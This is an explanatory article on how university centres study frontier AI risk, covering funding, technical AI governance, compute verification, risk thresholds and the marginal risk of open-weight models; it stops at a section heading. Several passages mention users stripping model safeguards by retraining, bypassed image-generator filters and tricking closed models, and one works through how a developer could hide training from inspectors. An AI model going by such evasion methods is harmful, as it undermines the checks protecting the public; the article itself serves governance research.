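# Frontier AI risk research at university governance centres

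## What university AI centres are and what they studied before 2023

University AI centres are research units that study how artificial intelligence affects people and institutions, and how governments, companies and courts should deal with it. Most draw on several departments and depend heavily on grants and gifts. By 2022 Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and Princeton each had at least one. Only a few of these centres then studied the possibility that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Many more took up the subject from 2023, and they chose quite different questions.

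*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but by 2026 it was far behind. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Researchers call the risk of extinction *existential risk*. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe in this sense, but a hiring program that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would not, although it would do real damage.

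A *research agenda* is a published or working list of the questions a centre aims to answer. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which lists it among its key papers. Many agendas are less formal, and readers have to infer them from what a centre funds and publishes.

### How a centre works

A centre can seldom appoint professors. Departments appoint them, and the centre shares the post or borrows some of the professor's time. Edward Felten, the first director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, held a joint appointment in computer science and the university's school of public affairs, according to the Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has the same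 arrangement on a larger scale. The institute counted 250 affiliated faculty from all seven of the university's schools in its *Annual Report 2022* (2023). One of them, Johannes Eichstaedt, was an HAI fellow and an assistant professor of psychology.

Professors of this kind depend on their departments for their careers, and above all for *tenure*, a permanent academic post awarded after a probationary period, mainly for publications. An assistant professor of computer science who publishes well for six or seven years can expect to get tenure, and may then change subject without risking her salary. If she spends those years writing briefings for legislators instead, she may have to leave. British universities no longer grant tenure in the strict legal sense, but their permanent lectureships offer similar security.

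Centres also recruit their own researchers, mostly on *soft money*, meaning that fixed-term grants pay for the posts rather than the university's core budget. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began this way. Its founders announced it in November 2012 without premises or long-term funding. A 2013 progress report by its acting manager, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, describes how a gift from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the first activities and bought part of the manager's time from FHI in Oxford. CSER had also applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, but later reported that the bid had failed in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. The alternative to soft money is an endowment, whose investment income supports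 a post indefinitely, but few centres can raise one. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* lists $6 million as the minimum gift for a single faculty member.

The centres' funding sources differ considerably. HAI took in $64.9 million in 2021–22, 88% of it from gifts and other income and 4% from sponsored research. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history by FHI researcher Anders Sandberg, the institute got 60% of its funding in its first eleven years from the Oxford Martin School, which the technology author James Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors.

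Donors do not necessarily choose a centre's research questions. John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford HAI, wrote in the institute's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) that "no outside entities set our research agenda". Yet a Stanford HAI (2022) brochure for companies offered members "research tokens" of $85,000 each to spend on Stanford projects that fit their own priorities. The two statements are compatible, because a company can direct more money to the work it prefers without setting the institute's agenda.

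Each centre formally belongs to a host department or school, which may control its contracts, recruitment and permission to raise funds, even when the centre has money to spend. FHI's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg recalls that in the early years academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and that new researchers had to produce work the wider academic community would understand. In 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, much of which went unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later freeze on all recruitment. The freeze is not in doubt, but he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and he was on one side of the quarrel that preceded Oxford's closure of the institute in 2024.

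Other hosts are less closely involved with their centres. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities hosted CSER and gave it logistical support. Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center, was part of the law school until May 2008, when Harvard made it a university-wide centre. The centre says it now reports to the provost, among others.

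A think tank has no host university. Its director and board can hire whom they like and change subject quickly, but they have no students to train and no permanent professorships to offer. One example is the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making organisation that describes itself as a think tank. A group can also move from one category to the other. FHI's Governance of AI Program left Oxford in 2021 and continued as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

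Company laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the frontier systems. Their researchers can examine a model before its release, but their employer decides what they may publish about it. Government institutes came later. Britain's, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with the companies, within a remit that ministers set. University researchers usually have less access to models than either group, but more freedom to publish unwelcome results.

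### The centres in 2022

| Centre | Founded | Host | Main funder | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Existential risk; AI safety and governance; biological risk |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge | Isaac Newton Trust, with matching donors | Extinction and collapse, from biology, the environment or AI |
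| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley | Leverhulme Trust | Near- and long-term effects of AI; the nature of intelligence |
| Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | 2019 | Stanford, university-wide | Private gifts | AI's effects on people; tools that extend human abilities; new AI techniques |
| Center for Research on Foundation Models | 2021 | Stanford HAI | HAI | How large general-purpose models work, their uses and social effects |
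| Berkman Klein Center | 1997 | Harvard, university-wide since 2008 | Private gifts | The internet, law and society; ethics and governance of AI |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2015 | Berkeley, School of Information | Hewlett Foundation | Future security problems; putting AI principles into practice |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | 2005 | Princeton, schools of engineering and public affairs | Private gifts | Privacy, security, technology regulation; later AI |

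Three of the American centres studied the internet before they studied AI. Princeton's first list of possible subjects included spam, spyware, medical privacy and electronic voting. Princeton University's *Gift expands impact of Center for Information Technology Policy* (2018), which announced an anonymous gift for a technology and democracy programme, listed AI first among the centre's subjects, followed by privacy, big data and cryptocurrencies. Harvard's centre had studied the internet and society since it was founded in 1997 with a gift from Jack and Lillian Berkman.

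Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) began with $15 million over 60 months. The Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2014) describes the money as funding for research on possible security scenarios and the technical, political and economic sides of each. This was more a method than a subject, and the centre applied it to AI with little difficulty. According to CLTC, its AI group published a study in 2020 of 35 attempts to put ethical principles for AI into practice. In 2022 the centre helped to launch the AI Policy Hub, a training programme for graduate students, with support from the Future of Life Institute.

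Stanford focused more on the technology itself. Its Center for Research on Foundation Models opened in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. A *foundation model* is a model that developers train on broad data at large scale so that others can adapt it to many tasks. GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was an early example. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) lists privacy, security, misuse and inequity among the risks to study. It also complains that the computing power and engineering skill needed to train such models had become concentrated in industry, so outsiders could not properly examine or improve them. The centre therefore set out to build open tools for training and evaluation.

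HAI's wider programme included little work on catastrophic risk. In August 2022 the institute announced six large research awards for projects on topics including social media algorithms, patient risk scores, the placement of immigrants and more efficient computing. None of the projects focused on catastrophic risk. The separate Stanford Center for AI Safety, which HAI counted among its partners, worked on making AI systems robust and trustworthy.

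### Catastrophic risk as an academic subject before 2023

Oxford researchers had studied AI risk for most of two decades by 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Milan Ćirković in 2008. AI was at first one of several dangers FHI studied, and for some years the institute spent more time on the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up its governance programme.

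Some of this work was speculative, but a good part of it dealt with ordinary problems of evidence that happen to be severe when the event in question has never occurred. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg took up one of them in 2010. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. The calculation may itself contain a mistake. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for the disaster, then

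P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The physicists have estimated only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in ten thousand, then the second term, the risk from a flawed argument, is one in ten million. That is a hundred times the published figure. For very small risks, the reliability of the reasoning can therefore matter more than the estimate it produces. Another group at the institute, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, used paleontological evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Sandberg regards the result as a strong case that human-made dangers are larger. Papers like these appeared in *Risk Analysis*, *Scientific Reports* and other established journals.

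Cambridge was the field's second home. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had a full-time team of fourteen at the time of its *About us*, and studied biological, environmental and AI risks and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. The Leverhulme Centre, funded by a ten-year grant, studied AI more broadly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the centre's announcement, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), that it would go beyond CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence to cover nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

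The field was small, and some people worked at more than one centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator before he became CSER's founding executive director. Bostrom led the Leverhulme Centre's Oxford branch, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, led its California branch. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Sandberg recalls that many of its topics once met with "sneers of derision", and says academic funders preferred subjects that had a track record and clearly belonged to a discipline.

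### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had used a general-purpose AI system. In March 2023 OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4. That same month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he and Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

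Governments responded quickly, taking up a topic that a few dozen academics had studied. On 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

University researchers took four main approaches. Many at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley treated the severe risks of frontier systems as a distinct research subject and asked how to govern those systems. A group at Stanford and Princeton first wanted to know how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine and a library. Researchers at MIT set out to collect and classify every kind of AI risk that anyone had described. Others, many of them at Harvard, began with rights, institutions and power, and asked who makes decisions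 about AI and whom it harms.

The researchers may have made these choices because they read the evidence differently. But they also had different donors, dealings with government, departments to satisfy and access to the models, and any of these could have influenced them. Dates alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, but FHI, at least, had already studied existential risk for twelve years when Open Philanthropy made its first major grant to the institute in 2017.

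## Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley: frontier risk as a research subject

Some researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley treat the governance of frontier AI models as a field of its own, because new models are less well understood than most certified products. Engineers who certify a medical scanner, for example, know what it is for and roughly how scanners fail. Developers train a frontier model for no single purpose, and they discover many of its abilities only by testing it, sometimes after release.

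The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* argues that past experience is a poor guide to the risks of a system with unprecedented capabilities. This gives developers especially strong reasons to assess those risks rigorously, and governments especially strong reasons to want to know what developers are building. Developers hold the training data, internal test results and unreleased models, and they profit from releasing those models. Governments need their own methods to check the developers' work, and many of these do not exist. For example, a government could easily pass a law limiting how much computation goes into a model, but its inspectors would have no reliable way to confirm that a company had obeyed it.

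Existing standards do little to fill the gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, and that risk managers normally begin with a product's intended use. A hospital can describe the intended use of a program that reads X-rays, but the developer of a chatbot for lawyers, schoolchildren and programmers cannot describe its intended use in any useful detail.

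Frontier risk research is only partly new. Ziosi and colleagues borrow their framework from general standards for risk and safety, and look to aviation and nuclear power for methods. The case for a separate field is strongest where the missing methods are technical, and Oxford has put much of its effort there.

### Oxford's AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin School, which had paid for most of the Future of Humanity Institute's early work, launched the initiative on 4 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. It started two other programmes the same day, one on climate policy and one on recovering metals from volcanic plumes. In the school's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), director Charles Godfray attributed the choice of AI to "dramatic recent advances" that were challenging existing forms of governance. The initiative was meant to anticipate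 the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation.

Its two directors are Robert Trager, a political scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) presents this combination of policy and technical staff as the initiative's main advantage, and adds that its affiliates hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and Britain's AI institute. That is the school's own account of its influence, but one clear contribution came from Marta Ziosi, who leads the initiative's work on best practices and helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

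By late 2025 the work had spread well beyond regulation in the narrow sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes workstreams on risk management and technical standards, on AI's social impacts, such as its effects on the financial system, and on the institutions AI governance will need. Ben Harack, a doctoral student, had led a report on how states could check one another's compliance with an international AI agreement. Toby Ord, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, was writing about trends in AI computing power.

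The initiative runs its technical programme jointly with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, with help from a philanthropic grant. Its doctoral students belong to that department or to computer science. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?*, each student has money for computing and two supervisors, one from engineering or computer science and the other from governance, policy or law. A student designing a data centre audit must therefore convince an engineer that it works and a policy specialist that a regulator could use it. Seven students joined in autumn 2025. They can study subjects such as the governance of computing infrastructure, audits that protect privacy, tests of models, and information security.

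### Open problems in technical AI governance

The programme is named after *technical AI governance*, meaning technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) sets out the field's most detailed agenda. The agenda came from more than one university, as Anka Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford and Ben Bucknall is one at Oxford.

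The paper sorts problems by *capacity*, meaning what someone needs to be able to do, and by *target*, meaning what they need to do it to. Four capacities apply to each of four targets. The table gives one simplified example for each of the 16 combinations.

| | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Find harmful material in a training set | Tell training apart from other work on a cluster of chips | Test reliably for dangerous abilities | Measure effects on users and society |
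| **Access** | Let outsiders study a dataset without exposing private information | Give academic researchers enough computing power | Let outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it | Let researchers study records of how people use a system |
| **Verification** | Confirm which data a developer used | Confirm where chips are and what they have run | Confirm that a model has the properties its developer claims | Confirm that the model on sale is the one auditors tested |
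| **Security** | Stop users extracting private training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of a model | Stop users removing a model's safeguards |

Two further capacities apply to all the targets. *Operationalisation* is turning a principle or legal duty into a procedure engineers can follow, and *ecosystem monitoring* is tracking how the development and use of AI are changing.

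*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes its catalogue as incomplete and is intended for technical researchers and funders who want to contribute to governance. In a talk on the paper, Bucknall described the technical work as "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". Most of the problems are also relevant to harms short of catastrophe. A method for confirming which data a developer used would help both an inspector looking for instructions on making pathogens and a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books.

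### Checking a claim about training computation

Verification is harder than it sounds. Suppose a law applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American executive order on AI of October 2023, and a developer claims that its new model falls below the line. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the computation *C* is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. The developer reports 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the limit.

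An inspector can make a second estimate from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. If the company used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, the training should have taken about 52 days. But the company has had the chips for 150 days. If it had trained the model for all 150 days, the total would have been just over 10²⁶ operations. The inspector therefore needs to know what the chips did for the other 98 days.

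The developer could say that its chips were answering customers' questions. To check this, the inspector needs records that the developer cannot alter, perhaps signed by the chips, and a way to tell training from other work without reading customers' messages. The inspector also needs to use sales records, inspections or a registry to make sure that the developer has no other chips.

Next, she has to connect the records to the model. The developer can save copies of the model at, say, 1,000 points in its training and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy as it goes along, so that it cannot invent a different history later. The inspector then picks 30 of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and compares the results with the saved copies. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the intervals, the chance that she finds at least one is

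1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The check takes only 3% of the original computation. But if the developer has hidden all its extra training in one interval, the inspector has only a 3% chance of choosing it. She could first check the intervals in which the model changed most, but a developer that was cheating carefully would expect her to do that.

Even an honest developer might fail the test, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and the small differences grow as training continues. The inspector has to allow for these differences without leaving room for fraud. She also needs to repeat the training where neither she nor a thief can copy the model, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Lawmakers also have to decide what counts. Developers now do more of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and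 gets rewards for success, and they may use one model to write training data for another. A law that counted only the first stage of training could miss much of this.

### Cambridge and the control of computing power

A report led partly from Cambridge, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), deals with the hardware side of the same problem. It argues that governments should pay more attention to chips because data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control. Anyone can copy these at almost no cost, but an advanced chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and power.

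The authors identify four useful properties of computing power. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill data centres and consume a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer. Computing power is easy to quantify. A few companies dominate the main steps in making the chips, so a government can influence the whole supply by dealing with a handful of firms. Governments can use these properties to see who can build advanced systems, steer computing power towards beneficial projects, or enforce rules.

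Some of the proposals resemble nuclear controls. The authors compare AI training with uranium enrichment, which also turns a controlled input into something potentially dangerous through a long and expensive process. They consider an international registry of AI chips, built-in limits on how many other chips each one can connect to, and a requirement that several parties agree before a risky training run begins. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, *Artificial intelligence*, calls the proposals exploratory and warns that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

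The claim that computing power is easy to measure and verify needs qualifying. Counting chips is fairly easy, but Reuel and colleagues list verifying what those chips have done as an open problem, and the example above shows why. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and that a small, specialised model could be dangerous without coming near a threshold. They also acknowledge that monitoring could threaten privacy or concentrate power among those who control the chips. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and imposing controls only where the risk justifies acting before harm occurs.

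Three Cambridge institutes led the work jointly with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Three of the paper's eight primary authors were affiliated with OpenAI and only one, Haydn Belfield, with Cambridge. Authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper, but the work was clearly not independent of the industry.

Cambridge's own programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, has a wider remit. The Leverhulme Centre and CSER run it under Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding director. Its researchers study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, look for actions that would be useful across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put them into practice. They use foresight exercises and participatory methods as well as technical analysis. Model test results provide some of the evidence, but the work also depends on judgements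 about politics and economics that laboratory tests cannot settle.

### Risk management as a process

Most of the tools in Reuel and colleagues' catalogue would supply evidence about AI systems. The 2026 agenda by Ziosi and colleagues covers how to decide what to do with that evidence. It follows the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each possibility is, compares the results with its limits, and then reduces any risk that is too high. The agenda lists open problems at each stage, 39 in all, and suggests who should work on them.

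In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies have few comparable figures and mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold back a model.

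A model's capabilities are only part of the risk it poses. Two models may be equally good at finding flaws in software, but one that anyone can download is more dangerous than one available only to vetted security staff. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a threshold based only on capability leaves out the people who might misuse the model, the defences they would face and the harm they could do. When companies compare each model with their last one or with a competitor's, every step may look small while the total risk keeps rising.

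The authors also classify the 39 problems by type. Only eight or nine come from a lack of scientific or technical consensus. At least 18 arise because frontier AI does not fit established risk management or challenges it, and most of the others arise because organisations fail to apply methods that are already widely agreed on. More research on AI models would not solve all of these problems. For example, an outside assessor may know exactly how to test a model but depend on the company that built it for payment, and that company may also define the scope of the test and have the power to block publication.

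Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions because they think the people closest to each problem are better placed to find them. They leave out the general activities of monitoring, communication and record-keeping. They also warn readers not to assume that an area with few listed problems is free of serious problems, since it may be too poorly understood to describe. The Oxford initiative keeps an online version of the agenda, which it plans to update.

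### Berkeley's standards and intolerable risks

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have written guidance that developers can apply now. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which applies to all kinds of AI. The current edition, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is a *profile*, a version of the general guidance for one class of system.

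The profile covers a model's life from planning to use. Developers should identify foreseeable misuse, set limits on risk, have testers attack the model, and consider the results before deciding whether to go ahead. Responsibility falls largely on those with the knowledge and ability to act. The company that trained a model should test it for dangerous abilities, because a small business that builds a customer-service program on top of it has neither the information nor the staff to do so.

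The profile is voluntary, which the Berkeley team sees as a weakness. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, the team called for mandatory standards, criteria for unacceptable risk, and regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the centre added a 67-page profile for AI agents, systems that can make decisions and pursue intermediate goals on their own.

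At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) responded with advice on setting these thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case and leaving a margin of safety, and they would rather have good thresholds soon than perfect ones too late.

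To apply the method to biological weapons, a developer could recruit two groups of biology graduates and give both the same planning task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of a weapon-maker. Both groups can use the internet, and the second can also use the model without its safeguards. Suppose 10% of the first group succeed. The developer and outside experts have agreed in advance that a rate of 20% in the second group would be intolerable. Because the test may miss abilities that a determined user would find, they set the threshold lower, at 15%. If the second group exceeds it, the developer does not release the model until new safeguards have brought the rate back down.

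The gap between the groups is an estimate of the model's marginal risk, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton have focused on. Detecting a small gap requires large groups. The developer would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

This is still a capability threshold, because it measures success at a planning task rather than an actual attack. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a more direct alternative. A company could say, for instance, that its model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This rule directly addresses the harm people care about, but someone has to estimate the probability, and there may be no past cases to go on. *Survey on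 thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which drew on an expert survey and a public consultation, found broad support for thresholds that combine technical measures with information about context. Respondents disagreed about whether to use computing power as a trigger, how to set thresholds and how many there should be.

### Whether the companies define the subject

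Critics can object that this approach adopts the companies' own ideas of what is dangerous. Developers' safety policies concentrate on a few risks, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. These dangers are serious, but they are also convenient for a company to choose, because most lie in the future or depend on a criminal, whereas discrimination or job losses may result from selling the product as intended. Academics who spend their time improving tests for the listed risks may make the list look more complete than it is. Links between the academics and the companies strengthen this suspicion. OpenAI staff helped to lead the report on computing power, and the Berkeley thresholds were meant to help companies keep a voluntary promise.

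The researchers have a good reply to the charge that they simply adopted the industry's view. Biological weapons are on the list because they could kill very large numbers of people, and the centres in Oxford and Cambridge were studying engineered pathogens well before AI companies had safety policies. Raman and colleagues' eight categories of risk include toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as the companies' usual subjects. Ziosi and colleagues do not start from a fixed list. They criticise developers for looking mainly at what models can do and too little at how people access and use them, and for often failing to leave the safety margins that regulatory documents require. They also discuss at length how a company can capture the outside assessors it pays.

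The objection is harder to answer when it concerns methods. Thresholds work best for harms that testers can count, and Ziosi and colleagues concede that capability thresholds are poorly suited to violations of fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous experiment. Even if discrimination is listed as a risk category, it is much less clear what number would represent an intolerable amount of it, or who would be entitled to choose that number.

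In their agenda, Ziosi and colleagues also name AI developers among the people who should work on 37 of the 39 problems. This is practical, since only the developers can change how they train and release their models. But their prominence means the research is mostly about how companies should manage the risks of frontier AI, and much less about whether companies should decide which risks the public has to accept.

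## Stanford and Princeton: measuring the added risk of a model

Much of what a chatbot could tell a would-be attacker is already in textbooks or on the internet, so the danger it adds may be much smaller than the danger of the information itself. Since 2023 researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy have argued that policy should depend on the added part, which they call *marginal risk*. Given the tools and defences that already exist,

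marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it.

The subtraction is simple, but both terms are hard to estimate, and the answer depends on what "without it" means.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The researchers developed the idea during a dispute over *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that releases such a model cannot take the copies back or see what people do with them, and users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. In August 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion with filters against pornography. Users easily bypassed them, and fake pornographic images of real people spread online.

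Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), a group with members at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and Oxford, examined the risks and benefits of releasing models openly, and other ways to obtain the benefits, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The Stanford and Princeton group thought fears about open models went beyond the evidence. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk the critical question and said there was still little evidence of it. They also warned that licensing, or liability for harm done by users, would probably fall hardest on open developers. Unlike a company that runs its model on its own servers, a developer that has published the parameters cannot watch for misuse and cut off offenders. A 2024 article in *Science* with the same title repeated the warning about regulation.

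Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published the full method in February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A week earlier, according to Stanford HAI, a US government agency had asked for public comment on more than 50 questions about open models. The paper's lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, but its 25 authors also included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which release or host open models.

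Kapoor and colleagues point out that the properties that make open models hard to control also make them useful. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can look inside an open model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly withdraw closed models. More people can decide what a model should and should not do. Kapoor and colleagues qualify some of these benefits. Some kinds of research need the training data as well as the parameters, for example, and open models are unlikely to weaken the few companies that dominate the chip market.

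### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst studying biological weapons would begin by identifying the threat, including the attacker's resources. She might choose a person with no laboratory training who has downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and wants to make a known virus. A state weapons programme would need a separate analysis, because its scientists already have most of the skills this person lacks.

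Next she estimates the existing risk, meaning how often such people try and how far they get with search engines, textbooks and online videos. Suppose 2% of them could complete the scientific work.

The third step is to examine existing defences. Some DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, governments control certain materials, and many people may be immune to older viruses. If these defences stop 95% of the attempts that get that far, 0.1% of all attempts succeed.

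The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after that. Suppose an experiment shows that the model doubles the share of people who can complete the scientific work, from 2% to 4%. The overall success rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points per attempt. The analyst can also compare the open model with a closed one. Users can sometimes trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards, so an open model may add less risk than it first appears to.

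Fifth, she considers how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. If better checks on DNA orders raised the share of attackers stopped to 99%, the success rate with the model would fall to 0.04%, lower than before its release. A critic could fairly answer that the same checks would have cut the rate to 0.02% if nobody had released the model. The analyst therefore has to say whether she is comparing the new rate with the rate before the release or with what the rate would be now without the model.

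Finally, she sets out her assumptions and uncertainties. For instance, she may have assumed that nobody will retrain the model on specialist biology data, although retraining could make it much more helpful to an attacker.

### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps. Six were incomplete, and four of those contained no evidence of marginal risk.

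| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing emails | None | Whether the emails get past existing filters |
| Cyberattacks using malware | None | Comparison with web searches or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether it persuades anyone, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information already online |
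| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Detailed comparison with closed models and older technology |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | Clear | None; the study covered all six steps |

Seger and colleagues wrote the cyberattack study. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and they did not require the studies to compare open models with anything. The scores therefore indicate how much a policymaker could conclude from each study about marginal risk, and are a poor guide to the quality of the work.

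The paper also applies the method to two new cases, with opposite results. The first is the use of AI to find flaws in software, where the paper judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and defenders could use the new ones too. In the paper's own test, ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 both found the flaw in the same piece of code. The paper assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption looks weaker now. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

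The paper's second case is sexual images of real people made without their consent, where it finds considerable marginal risk and documented harm. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model adapted to depict a particular person lets others make them with almost no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so it is too late to stop them spreading. The paper recommends acting against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

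### Experiments in biology

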